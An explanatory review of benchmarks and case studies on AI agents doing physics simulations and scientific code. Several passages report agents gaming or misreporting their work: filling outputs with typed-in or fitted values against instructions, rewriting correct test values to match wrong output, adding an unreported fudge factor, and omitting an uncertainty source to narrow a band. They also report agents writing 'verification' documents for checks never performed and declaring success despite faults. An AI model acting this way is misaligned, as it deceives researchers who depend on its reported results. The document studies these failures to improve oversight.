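PRBench, the source of several earlier examples, tests whether an agent can reproduce a physics paper's results from the paper alone. Its 30 tasks come from more than 20 research groups at Peking University. Experts first reproduced each paper's results and saved the correct numbers and a marking scheme. The agent receives the paper and instructions, writes and runs code, and submits its data as tables. A second agent marks the work using the experts' numbers and marking scheme.

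Accuracy of the data counts for 60 percent of the overall score and correctness of the code for 30 percent. Understanding the method and delivering everything requested count for 5 percent each. Qiu and colleagues ran every agent three times on each task and averaged the scores:

| Harness and model | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 92% | 34% |
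| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 36% | 16% | 90% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 62% | 22% | 11% | 81% | 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% | 19% | 9% | 84% | 18.5% |
| OpenCode, MiniMax 2.7 | 56% | 16% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 51% | 19% | 11% | 67% | 18% |

The agents could usually identify the paper's equations and deliver the right set of files, but most of the numbers in those files were wrong. Someone who checked only the best agent's method description and file list would have rated it much higher than someone who checked its data. Qiu and colleagues counted a reproduction as complete only if all four scores were above 90 percent, and no agent achieved this on any task.

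Some programs failed by running out of memory or time, which is easy to notice. Qiu and colleagues do not break the failures down by type, so these scores do not give a rate of silent failure. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current agents can do.

In several tasks, an agent wrote plausible simulation code but ran into an error, slow convergence or a long running time. It then filled the output files with typed-in values, or with values from simplified formulas or fitted curves, instead of simulation results. The instructions had explicitly banned typed-in results. In the task on quantum chains, the fabricated data were wrong by orders of magnitude in several figures.

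The electrodynamics scripts that produced no data came from a run with Codex, the harness that scored best. The agent missed a sign of failure much easier to spot than a wrong factor of 2, because recognising an empty result requires no knowledge of the theory.

### Simulations of a different problem

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted silent failures more directly in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*. Their benchmark, MooseBench, contains 220 requests for physical simulations, each with an expert's solution. The simulations run in MOOSE, a widely used open-source finite element program. A MOOSE user writes an input file that lists the physical effects one by one, and each entry adds a known term to the equations. For a heated rod, one entry might describe conduction, another the heat supply, and two more the temperatures at the ends.

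Leaving out an entry often produces no error message. If the file contains no condition for one end of the rod, MOOSE treats that end as insulated. Suppose the rod has length 1 and conductivity 1, is heated at a rate of 1 everywhere, and should have both ends at temperature zero. The highest temperature is then 1/8, in the middle. If a model omits the condition at the right end, the temperature rises along the whole rod and reaches 1/2 at that end. The simulation still converges and gives a smooth curve, but the peak temperature is four times the correct value.

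#### Reading the equations from the input file

Because each entry corresponds to a term, Song and colleagues could write a program, the verifier, that reconstructs the equations without running the simulation or using a language model. It looks up each entry in a table of known terms and finds the coefficients. It also records the boundary conditions, the starting conditions and whether the problem changes over time. Then it compares each item with its counterpart in the expert's file and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved.

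The verifier counts two numbers as matching if they differ by no more than one part in a million. It adds up terms of the same kind, so conduction entries with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 match a single entry with a coefficient of 1. But it does not do algebra on formulas, so if one file gives the conductivity as 1 + x and the other as x + 1, it marks the item as unresolved.

Song and colleagues tested the verifier by changing the experts' files. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics the same, whereas a simple comparison of the entries would have flagged 742 of them. They also planted 1,313 errors, such as a missing term or a reversed sign. The verifier accepted none of these; it flagged 1,286 and gave no verdict on the other 27.

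The verifier is therefore reliable for the kinds of error it covers, but it does not check whether the grid is fine enough or the solver converged. A mistake in an expert's file would also count against the model, and one revision corrected mistakes in 34 of the 220 files.

#### What the verifier found

Three models wrote their input files directly from the request. In a second experiment, models first wrote down the equations and conditions they intended to use.

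| Model | Inputs that ran | Passed every check | Violated the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Directly from the request* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 55 (60%) |
| *After writing a specification* | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 132 | 39 | 75 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 17 | 52 (67%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 110 | 29 | 73 (66%) |
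| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 37 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 75 | 40 (30%) |

The remaining inputs in each row had unresolved items but no confirmed violation. The second experiment also included two small Qwen3 models, but only 9 and 8 of their 220 inputs ran.

These are error rates for first drafts. Unlike an agent, each model wrote its file in one call and could not run it, look at the output or revise it. The GPT models also had their reasoning effort set to "none", and the Qwen3 models ran in non-thinking mode. GPT-6 Sol's 68 percent may therefore be much higher than a user would see if the model had reasoning switched on and could test its file.

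Song and colleagues counted an input as having run if it started a solve, even if it then stopped with an error, so their count includes some visible failures. In the first experiment, 272 of the 348 inputs that ran also finished. Of those that finished, between 39 and 56 percent violated the reference, depending on the model, so later crashes do not explain the result.

Most of the violations concerned the physics. Of the 180 violating inputs in the first experiment, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition; some had both. Seven differed from the reference only in the size of the region or the length of time simulated.

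To find out whether the violations affected the answers, Song and colleagues ran the models' inputs for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the experts' solutions. Among the outputs they could compare, 56 of the 63 with a violation were off by more than 1 percent, compared with 6 of the 48 that passed every check. The median error was 1.93 for outputs with a violation and 0.000037 for those that passed. On this scale, a field of zeros has an error of 1 and a field with every sign reversed has an error of 2.

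#### Asking the models to repair their inputs

Song and colleagues then gave seven models one attempt to repair their own inputs. Each model received either an instruction to check its work, the log from MOOSE, or the verifier's report. A real user would have no expert solution, so the verifier compared the input with the specification the model had written. Each input's score was the weighted share of checks it passed when compared with the expert's version.

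Telling the five GPT models to check their own work raised their scores only slightly. They started between 0.62 and 0.81 and gained between 0.004 and 0.021. The verifier's report raised GPT-6 Sol's score by 0.042 but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.033.

In 28 of the 35 cases in which the verifier's report left GPT-5.4 mini with a lower score, the model had misread the request in its specification but written the correct input. The verifier pointed out the disagreement, and the model changed the input to match the wrong specification. Running the inputs would not have revealed the damage. For GPT-5.4, more inputs ran after repair with the report (143) than after a self-check (138), although the report had made the physics worse on average.

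Song and colleagues corrected the errors in the specifications in three steps, and the report became more useful after each one. After the third, it worked better than self-checking for all three models whose results it had previously made worse.

### Results without a warning

Rawat and Flek studied CMBAgent, an open-source system in which several language-model agents work together on astrophysics. Fourteen of their 18 tasks required calculations with CAMB, the program for the cosmic microwave background. They compared CMBAgent with and without access to CAMB's documentation, and also tried a single call to GPT-4o-mini with no agent system around it. Each of the three made ten attempts at each task, and Rawat and Flek sorted the 420 attempts into four classes:

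- *Code failure:* the attempt did not produce a data file of roughly the right size and range.
- *Wrong parameters:* the file was valid, but the code gave CAMB the wrong physical inputs.
- *Wrong computation:* the inputs were mostly right, but the resulting curve was inaccurate.
- *Correct:* both the inputs and the curve were close enough to the reference.

The agent system replaced many of the single call's crashes with silent failures. The single call failed visibly, with code failures in about 91 percent of attempts. CMBAgent without documentation produced a valid file in 62 percent of attempts, but around three quarters of those files, or about 47 percent of all attempts, fell into the wrong-computation class, meaning that they contained an inaccurate curve despite mostly correct inputs.

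With the documentation, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1. The remaining failures were mostly in two tasks, the one with the amplitude error of about 100,000 and the one where the curve was averaged into one number. The system scored 0.09 and 0.02 on these tasks, and the documentation did not cover the units or later processing they needed.

The classes use a lenient tolerance. A curve counts as accurate if it scores at least 0.5 on a mixture of three measures of agreement. For example, if the correct curve is a straight line from 0 to 1 and the program returns values 50 percent too high everywhere, the returned curve scores about 0.70 by Rawat and Flek's formula and counts as accurate. A stricter tolerance would put more attempts into the wrong-computation class.

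The other four tasks resembled real research. For these, CMBAgent worked in a mode with planning and review, and had up to five attempts at each. Rawat and Flek looked for warnings about known problems with the data or the fit, and judged that the system failed to give proper warnings on each of the four, including the supernova task in which it reported a Hubble constant that the data could not determine.

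Another task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from how fast the galaxy rotates. A heavy, spread-out cloud of dark matter and a lighter, more concentrated one can produce similar rotation speeds over the measured region (a degeneracy). The five attempts gave masses from about 10¹⁰ to 8 × 10¹² times the mass of the Sun, whereas the published value is about 9 × 10¹¹. In one attempt the agent noted that the range of good fits was elongated, but in none did it warn that its estimate might be unreliable. The results differed by a factor of about 800, but someone who ran the task only once would see a single estimate with an error bar.

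The system also gave confident but inconsistent answers about exoplanets. It had to find the mass at which the relation between a planet's mass and radius changes. In one attempt, it answered 203 Earth masses, while the published value is 127 ± 17.

Rawat and Flek say in their conclusion that they used GPT-4o-mini throughout, but their methods section mentions only CMBAgent's default settings for the agent system. If the conclusion is right, the rates come from a model far weaker than those scientists use now.

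### Checking the file but not the values

Qiu and colleagues looked for systematic debugging in the trajectories, the records of what each agent did, and found all four kinds of checks described in the earlier sections "largely absent". They reported no count, so it is unclear how many trajectories contained such a check or whether some models did better than others.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) gives counts for newer models. It tests 12 models on 146 tasks in scientific software, such as fluid simulators and programs for analysing medical images. The agents see screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, usually for up to 100 steps. Graders then examine the files the agents leave behind.

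Of the 1,530 runs in the trajectory analysis, 402 received full marks, 667 ended without an answer, and 400 produced a well-formed file with wrong content. The most common failure, a missing answer, was easy to see. But a well-formed answer was about as likely to be wrong as right, although this average covers very different models and tasks.

#### Declaring success in OpenFOAM

Fourteen of the tasks used OpenFOAM, a program for simulating fluids. For each problem, the agent had to submit solutions on a coarse and a fine grid. The grader restarted its own solver from the submitted data, which should barely change if the solution is a true one. It also checked whether important quantities converged between the two grids.

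Of the 168 runs, 77 passed and 91 failed. In 18 of the failures, about one for every four runs that passed, the agent declared the task done without noticing a wrong setting or a loss of information during export. The agents had checked the number of rows and the shape of the files, which can reveal a truncated file but not a wrong velocity. When an agent ended a failed run itself, it typically had 66 steps left, so it was not short of steps.

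Of the 25 failed runs that delivered both solutions, 8 had already displayed signs of the fault on screen, such as numbers with too few digits or a solver that had not fully converged.

Checking a value could reveal an error in time to fix it. Kimi K3 printed the pressure at the same reference point on both grids and found that the fine-grid simulation had kept a setting meant for the coarse grid. It reran the simulation and exported the new result at step 96 of 100. The earlier export would have scored zero.

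In a less serious case, GPT-5.6 Sol simulated turbulent channel flow correctly but exported the data with six significant digits instead of the required eight. It then calculated the average velocity as 17.5451976, but the task specified 17.5451965. The agent had the right check and the right number to compare with, but it declared the task done anyway. Many researchers would accept an error this small, so this run failed only by the task's standard. Five of the 18 undetected failures involved six-digit exports.

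#### Implausible numbers on the screen

Another 14 tasks used the commercial simulator Ansys Fluent. In seven runs, the screen showed a physically implausible number, such as zero drag on a cylinder in a moving fluid, or a peak speed of 16.2 metres per second in a channel that fluid entered at 1 metre per second. None of the seven agents found the mistake in its setup, and one, GPT-5.6 Luna, divided a peak velocity by ten instead.

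Two runs of one task show how much depends on an agent's response to an implausible number. The agents had to measure the drag on a cylinder, then calculate how it would respond to changes in the cylinder's shape. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra both forgot to select the cylinder's surface and got a drag of 0 newtons. Kimi K3 suspected this mistake, corrected it and got 1,271.7 newtons. Terra called the zero "not a credible total cylinder drag" but concluded that the surface was selected and the error was elsewhere. Its second calculation stopped after 1 iteration instead of 27, and Terra reported the resulting number.

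Outright invention was rare in these tasks. Of the 102 Fluent runs without full marks, two reported values that no solver had produced.

#### Checks that cannot fail

Some agents checked their values against a source that contained the same error. In an astronomy task, GPT-5.6 Terra had to subtract the background from 1,427 detected X-ray counts. The background in the measured circle was about 2 counts, so the correct answer was 1,424.92. Terra subtracted 16.28, which was the uncertainty of the background measurement, and entered 1,410.72 in a spreadsheet. It later opened the spreadsheet and took its own number as the correct value.

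Even the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, made a mistake of this kind. To align a radar image with an ordinary satellite image, it matched four points, then measured the error at those same points and reported an average of about 2.8 pixels. The fit had been adjusted to those points, so a small error there was almost guaranteed. At 104 other points, the error was 216 pixels.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

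The researchers counted different things:

| Source | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Any of four scores at or below 90% | All agents, on every task |
| Song and colleagues | Equations or conditions that differ from the expert's | 30–68% of inputs that ran |
| Rawat and Flek, no documentation | Mostly correct inputs but an inaccurate curve | About 47% of all attempts |
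| *OSWorld-Science*, OpenFOAM tasks | Agent declares success despite an undetected fault | 11% of all runs |

The choice of denominator alone can change which model looks worse. In MooseBench, 60 percent of the DeepSeek V4 Flash inputs that ran violated the reference, compared with 41 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a share of all 220 requests, the rates were 25 percent for DeepSeek and 27 percent for Claude. Fewer of DeepSeek's inputs ran, so more of its failures were visible. The first pair of rates matters more to a scientist who only looks at results from code that runs.

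The tolerances differ even more. The verifier treats a coefficient as wrong if it is off by more than one part in a million, and the OpenFOAM grader can fail a correct solution because it has six digits. Rawat and Flek's classes can accept a curve that is 50 percent too high.

A wrong result also differs from an unnoticed one. The models in MooseBench could not notice errors in their results because they never saw their simulations run. The OpenFOAM count covers only agents that could inspect their results and still declared success. Rawat and Flek looked for warnings only in the four research tasks, two of which they built around data insufficient to answer the question.

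The most useful figure for a scientist would be the share of finished-looking results that are wrong, and the OpenFOAM tasks come closest to providing it. Agents delivered both solutions in 102 runs, and about a quarter of those runs (25) failed. The share falls to about a fifth if the five correct solutions with too few digits count as successes. It also depends heavily on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 13, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed one.

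## How agents' own tests miss errors

Agents that submit wrong programs have usually tested them first. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which an agent finished but submitted a wrong program, and every run included some kind of check. Most of the checks were too narrow or too general to reveal the error, and in some runs the agent saw a discrepancy and explained it away. Two physicists who supervised Claude through long projects describe similar failures in more detail.

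### The study of 249 failed runs

Hamdi and colleagues gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis. Some tasks needed only a short routine, such as one that calculates the stress in a metal bar stretched until it deforms permanently. Others needed a complete solver, such as one for a vibrating three-dimensional body. The specifications gave even the order of the numbers in each array, so vague instructions probably explain few of the failures. The researchers graded the programs against reference implementations, using inputs the agents had not seen.

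Each model attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues wrote for the study, lets agents only run Python code and submit a program. Hamdi and colleagues prompted these agents to write tests, run them and revise the program if the tests failed. OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, adds a terminal, a web browser and files that persist between steps, and lets agents delegate work to other agents. The only OpenHands instructions Hamdi and colleagues mention are to save the program in a particular file and end the session, but the OpenHands agents also tested their work.

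Of the 1,020 runs, 677 produced a correct program and 249 a wrong one. The other 94 ended without a submission, nearly always because the agent had used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. So 27 percent of the submitted programs were wrong, but the share varied widely between models:

| Model | Programs submitted | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 164 | 19 | 12% |
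| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 26 | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 144 | 37 | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 153 | 59 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 165 | 68 | 41% |

To find out why the agents' checks had missed the errors, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the failed trajectories and drew up six categories. Three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then labelled all 249 runs separately. Each judge received the task, the trajectory, the submitted program, the reference implementation and the grading results, and could give a run several labels. The three judges chose exactly the same labels for 104 runs. For the other 145, a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, made the final decision and was instructed not to go by majority vote.

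| Why the checks missed the error | Runs | Share | Judges' agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few kinds of case | 182 | 73.1% | 0.61 |
| Agent relied on generic consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% | 0.67 |
| Tests shared the program's error | 71 | 28.5% | 0.73 |
| Agent changed the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| Agent changed the program after testing it | 15 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
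| Tolerance was too loose | 11 | 4.4% | 0.55 |
| No check at all | 0 | 0% | |

Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. It is more informative than percent agreement for rare labels. For the label "loose tolerances", any two judges agreed about 97 percent of the time, but mostly because neither had assigned it, so kappa was only 0.55.

The final shares also depend on the fourth model. In every category, the final share is higher than the three judges' average. For tests that shared the program's error, the average was 23.4 percent and the final share was 28.5 percent. People helped develop the categories, but language models assigned all the final labels, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

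### Narrow tests and generic checks

GPT-5.6 Sol tested its solver for the vibrating body only on a unit cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The solver passed all of these tests but failed when Hamdi and colleagues ran it on a distorted mesh.

A cube is an unusually easy test case. Finite element programs typically calculate slopes inside a standard cube, then use the Jacobian matrix to convert them to the coordinates of the real element. If the real element is also a cube lined up with the axes, every entry off the matrix's diagonal is zero, so a program that mistakenly swaps the matrix's rows and columns still gets the right answer.

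Swapping the rows and columns can give wrong slopes on other shapes. For example, let ξ and η be the coordinates in a standard square, and let the real element be a leaning parallelogram with x = ξ + η/2 and y = η. A quantity equal to x has a slope of 1 in the x direction and 0 in the y direction, but a program that makes the swap returns 0.75 and 0.5. Hamdi and colleagues do not identify the mistake in GPT-5.6 Sol's program, but a cube would hide this one.

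On the same task, GLM-5.2 took three generic checks as confirmation that its formulas were right. The stiffness matrix was symmetric, the body responded correctly to rigid motion, and the Jacobian determinant was correct for a unit cube. Its solver also failed on the distorted mesh.

Swapped rows and columns would pass at least two of these three checks, because the swap does not change a determinant or affect the symmetry of the stiffness matrix. The usual formula for that matrix is BᵀDB, where B converts movements into strains and D describes the material. If D is symmetric, the result is symmetric whatever numbers B contains, so the symmetry check cannot detect wrong numbers in B. It can still catch some other mistakes, such as putting an entry in the wrong place when combining the elements.

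In 137 of the 249 runs, the agent both tested too few kinds of case and relied on generic checks. These were the two most common labels, and 220 runs had at least one of them.

### Tests with the same mistake as the program

In 71 runs, the expected values in the agent's tests relied on the same error or untested assumption as its program. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter in the stretched-bar task and used the same interpretation to calculate its tests' expected values. The tests therefore passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

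Hamdi and colleagues do not say which parameter it was, but the metal's hardening parameter is a plausible example. When a bar is stretched beyond its yield stress, the stress keeps rising, but more slowly. A hardening parameter of 20,000 megapascals (MPa) could mean the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain or per unit of total strain. Suppose a steel bar with a stiffness of 200,000 MPa and a yield stress of 250 MPa is stretched by 1 percent. The stress is 409 MPa on the first reading and 425 MPa on the second. Both look reasonable, and if an agent uses the second reading in both its program and its tests, the two will agree.

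More tests of the same kind would not help. Tests below the yield stress would pass under either interpretation, because the parameter has no effect there. The agent would need an independent expected value, such as one from a published worked example. Because of findings like this, Hamdi and colleagues tried giving the testing to a separate agent.

The mix of labels differed between models. Tests that shared the program's error accounted for 7 of Claude Opus 5's 19 failures, and narrow tests accounted for 10. For GPT-5.6 Luna's 68 failures, the counts were 11 and 59. This is weak evidence that stronger models test more widely, so that misunderstandings make up more of their remaining failures. It is weak because Kimi K3 had the highest proportion of shared errors, 16 of 37.

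### Changed tests, late edits and loose tolerances

In 30 runs, the agent saw a discrepancy and changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, instead of correcting the program. For example, in another task on a metal bar, Kimi K3 wrote a test that compared its program's output with the correct stress, and the program failed. Kimi K3 then replaced the correct value in the test with a calculation that matched the program's output. The revised test passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

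These runs are worse in one respect than those with narrow tests, because the agent already had the evidence it needed. But changing a test is sometimes right. Agents make mistakes in tests as well as in programs, and a disagreement between the two does not by itself show which is wrong. The agent should change the expected value only for a reason based on the theory.

In 15 runs, the agent tested one version of its program and submitted another. In the same bar task, GPT-5.6 Luna's program passed its tests, but Luna then changed how the program updated the permanent strain and submitted it without retesting it. The new version returned a negative value for the accumulated permanent strain, which can never fall below zero, so a one-line assertion would have stopped the program.

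Fourteen of these 15 runs used SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the most recent execution had ended with exit code 0. SimpleAgent did not check that the submitted code was the code that had just run. GPT-5.6 Luna produced ten of the 15 runs, although it ranked third among 15 models when it only had to write tests.

The least common problem was a loose tolerance, which occurred in 11 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna tested a solver for the vibrating body with an absolute tolerance larger than the expected movement, so a solver that returned zero everywhere would have passed. The submitted solver failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

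### How far the percentages apply

Hamdi and colleagues labelled only failed runs, so the percentages don't measure how much each weakness raises the risk of a wrong program. The agents may have tested the 677 correct programs just as narrowly. If so, narrow testing would be a poor sign that a particular program is wrong, though a good reason to distrust an agent's tests in general. Hindsight also affects the labels, because any tests that a wrong program passes must have missed something, and the judges knew that each program was wrong and could see which inputs exposed the error.

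About a third of the failed runs may largely reflect difficulty with one set of formulas, the shape functions that describe how a plate element called the Specht triangle bends. Only 2 of 60 agent runs succeeded when the task was to write these functions, and 4 of 60 succeeded when it was to write a complete plate solver using such elements. When Hamdi and colleagues supplied working shape functions for the same solver, 43 of 60 runs succeeded. The first two tasks were the hardest, and they account for 114 of the 343 runs that did not produce a correct program.

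All the tasks came from one field and had precise specifications and a single right answer, so an agent analysing noisy measurements might fail in other ways. Within the study, the main findings hardly depended on the harness, and better tools for running code did not eliminate narrow tests or generic checks. Narrow tests appeared in 72 percent of the failed SimpleAgent runs and 75 percent of the failed OpenHands runs, and generic checks appeared in 71 and 70 percent, respectively.

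### A fudge factor that passed every test

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes one project in which a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, the agent wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The reference implementation was CLASS-PT, an established program written in C.

Nguyen set rules before the agent wrote any code:

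- Write the tests first, using output from CLASS-PT as the expected values.
- Compare the programs at several sets of cosmological parameters.
- Keep a shared log of what worked and what failed, because each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.
- Print at most 10 lines when a test passes and 20 when it fails, so that test output doesn't crowd out other information the model needs.
- Use no fudge factors.

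A fudge factor is a number with no basis in the theory, tuned to make results match. The last rule required the agent to find the bug if a test failed because of a 0.2 percent error. Nguyen also ran several sessions in parallel when a bug had more than one plausible cause.

Nguyen documented 15 issues. The agent solved ten alone by comparing intermediate values with those from CLASS-PT until it found the first mismatch. In one case, it had stored a matrix row by row, but the library expected columns. Nguyen helped solve two more issues faster by noticing that numbers were the wrong size. One of these issues was an extra factor of h³, where h is the Hubble constant divided by 100. Since h is about 0.67, the factor makes a curve about 70 percent too low everywhere without changing its shape, so comparing shapes would not reveal the error.

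The remaining three issues needed Nguyen's knowledge of the physics. The count of 15 is partly a matter of judgement because it includes adding and removing the same fudge factor as separate issues. Nguyen accepts that 13 or 14 would also be reasonable.

#### Thirty-three sessions in an unsuitable structure

CLAX-PT calculates nine power spectra, curves that show how strongly matter or galaxies cluster at each scale. After 24 sessions, the three simplest spectra agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1 percent, but the other six were off by 8 to 86 percent.

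Those six describe clustering as astronomers observe it. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from the redshift of its light, which also depends on the galaxy's motion towards or away from us, so clustering looks different along the line of sight than across it. The six spectra average clustering over direction with different weights. The quadrupole, for instance, measures the difference between clustering along and across the line of sight.

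The error came from how the agent's code handled a slight ripple in the spectra, left by sound waves in the early universe. Large-scale flows of matter have since blurred the ripple, and in the observed spectra the blurring is stronger along the line of sight. The code averaged over direction using polynomial formulas derived in advance, which are correct only if the blurring is the same in every direction.

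For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, added terms and changed the integration method within this structure. Each change improved one spectrum and made another worse. The log contained no repeated attempts, so the shared-memory rule was working, but no choice of coefficients could have fixed all six spectra.

These tests detected the error, unlike those in most of the runs that Hamdi and colleagues studied, but the agent misjudged what kind of error it was. When Nguyen asked whether the structure could represent the physics at all, the agent defended its design and went back to adjusting coefficients. It changed its approach only when Nguyen pointed out that the blurring depends on direction. It then rewrote the code in one session to calculate the full spectrum at several angles and average the results numerically. The errors fell to between 1 and 2 percent, and four of the six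 spectra came within 1 percent.

The agent had found the relevant part of CLASS-PT in its first sessions but chose to copy a simpler part. Nguyen did not test whether pointing the agent back to the relevant part, without explaining the physics, would have been enough.

#### The formula

After the rewrite, only the two quadrupoles still failed, by 1 to 2 percent at scales near the ripple. The agent traced the problem to this formula:

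P_tree(k) = P_nw(k) + e^(−k²Σ²)·(1 + k²Σ²)·P_w(k).

Here k is the wavenumber (larger k means smaller scales), P_nw is the smooth part of the spectrum, P_w is the ripple, and Σ² measures the blurring. The exponential shrinks the ripple. *Tree* refers to the first stage of the calculation, before the program adds a correction.

*Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (2020), which introduced CLASS-PT, explains that the extra term k²Σ² prevents double counting. The exponential already includes the blurring, but the later correction includes some of it again, which lowers the ripple by roughly k²Σ²·e^(−k²Σ²)·P_w. The formula adds this amount in advance to cancel the reduction. The theory determines the size of the term, so it needs no tuning.

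The agent nevertheless multiplied the extra term by an adjustable number α, which, going by Nguyen's description, turned the bracket into (1 + α·k²Σ²). It tried values from 0 to 1 and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1 percent of CLASS-PT. All the tests passed, and the agent saved the change as a finished fix.

The agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula, so it did not report α as a violation of the rule against fudge factors. The theory does have free parameters, such as those describing how closely galaxies follow matter, but each represents a specific physical effect. No derivation produces α, and it appears nowhere in CLASS-PT.

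#### Why one set of parameters hid the error

The formula had the wrong amount of blurring for the observed spectra, because it ignored direction. The 2020 paper on CLASS-PT gives the correct replacement for Σ²:

Σ_tot²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)·Σ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)·δΣ².

In this formula, μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, f is the growth rate of cosmic structure, and δΣ² is a second measure of the blurring. Across the line of sight, μ = 0 and the formula reduces to Σ². Along the line of sight, μ = 1, so the second term vanishes and the formula gives (1 + f)²Σ².

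A simplified calculation, restricted to the line of sight and a scale where k²Σ² = 0.25, shows how a tuned number can match this effect. With f = 0.72, roughly its value in the standard cosmological model at the redshift Nguyen used, the correct exponent is 1.72² × 0.25, or 0.74. The correct formula therefore multiplies the ripple by (1 + 0.74)·e^(−0.74), which is 0.83. The agent's formula multiplies it by (1 + 0.25α)·e^(−0.25), which is also 0.83 if α is about 0.26.

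If f changes to 0.50 and everything else stays the same, the correct factor rises to 0.89, but the agent's stays at 0.83 because it doesn't depend on f. α would have to be about 0.57 for the two to match again. A tuned number can match the right physics at a single set of parameters, and the difference appears only when the parameters change.

However, Nguyen's tests compared several cosmologies from the beginning and still missed the error in α. Nguyen does not report how large the errors were at the other parameter values. The tests may have missed the error in α because the ripple is so small. If the ripple makes up 5 percent of the spectrum, the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 changes the total by only 0.3 percent, well within a tolerance of 1 percent. Testing the ripple with the smooth part removed would be much more sensitive.

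Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts the statistics of the cosmic microwave background. The agent had instructions to keep writing and running tests against the established program CLASS. For a while it tested with only one standard set of parameters, which Mishra-Sharma says drastically reduced its chances of catching bugs.

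#### Setting α to zero

Nguyen caught the fudge factor, α, in the same session, 50 minutes after the agent added it. When asked whether α came from a derivation or from the CLASS-PT source code, the agent confirmed that it came from neither. A test with α = 0 gave numerical evidence of the fudge, as errors in the three simpler spectra rose above 1 percent.

Those three spectra don't involve the line of sight, so the original formula was right for them and α should have been 1. Suppose again that the ripple is 5 percent of the spectrum and k²Σ² = 0.25. Setting α to 0 removes 0.25·e^(−0.25), or 19 percent, of the ripple, which is about 1 percent of the spectrum. Setting it to 0.27 removes 14 percent of the ripple, or 0.7 percent of the spectrum. On this rough estimate, 0.27 was a compromise that brought the quadrupoles within the limit and made the simpler spectra worse, but not by enough to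 fail.

Setting a tuned number to zero, or to the value the theory predicts, is an easy test that doesn't need a new oracle. It shows which results depend on the number, and the tester can then ask whether they should. The test alone can't show that the number is a fudge factor, because removing a real physical term also makes results worse.

The agent fixed the error with three lines of code, moving the formula into the existing loop over the angles and using the blurring for each angle. All nine spectra then passed without α.

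Nguyen concludes that the supervision rules mattered more than the model's ability. The project can't really establish this, because it had only one supervisor, one set of rules and no comparison with another model. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so there was little chance to see the supervisor's advice make things worse. The log did not record who proposed each fix, so those attributions come from Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's own review of the sessions.

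### Plots that matched for the wrong reasons

Claude had also adjusted numbers to get agreement in an earlier project. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a particle physics calculation that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out in the last two weeks of December 2025. Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, supervised the agent only through text prompts and never edited a file himself. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution.

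After three days, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with plots in which the theory agreed with simulations. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. He questioned one term containing ln 3, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem".

Claude corrected many mistakes over the next couple of days. After that, when asked in general terms to double-check the work, it found nothing more, although serious errors remained. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band based on three standard sources of uncertainty. Claude left out one of them because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. The paper's central formula was also wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm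 that this was the problem.

When Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas reduced to known results, it wrote documents labelled as verification without really doing the check, and they contained coefficients found nowhere in the paper. These invented coefficients and the adjusted uncertainty band are closer to fabrication than to an honest mistake in testing.

Requests for particular checks worked much better than general ones. Schwartz took Claude through the standard checks in the field, which took it about five minutes each, and every one revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude evidently could do these checks but had not chosen them itself. This comparison comes from one physicist's account of a single project, not from an experiment on prompts. The account was published by the company that makes the model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several generations old.

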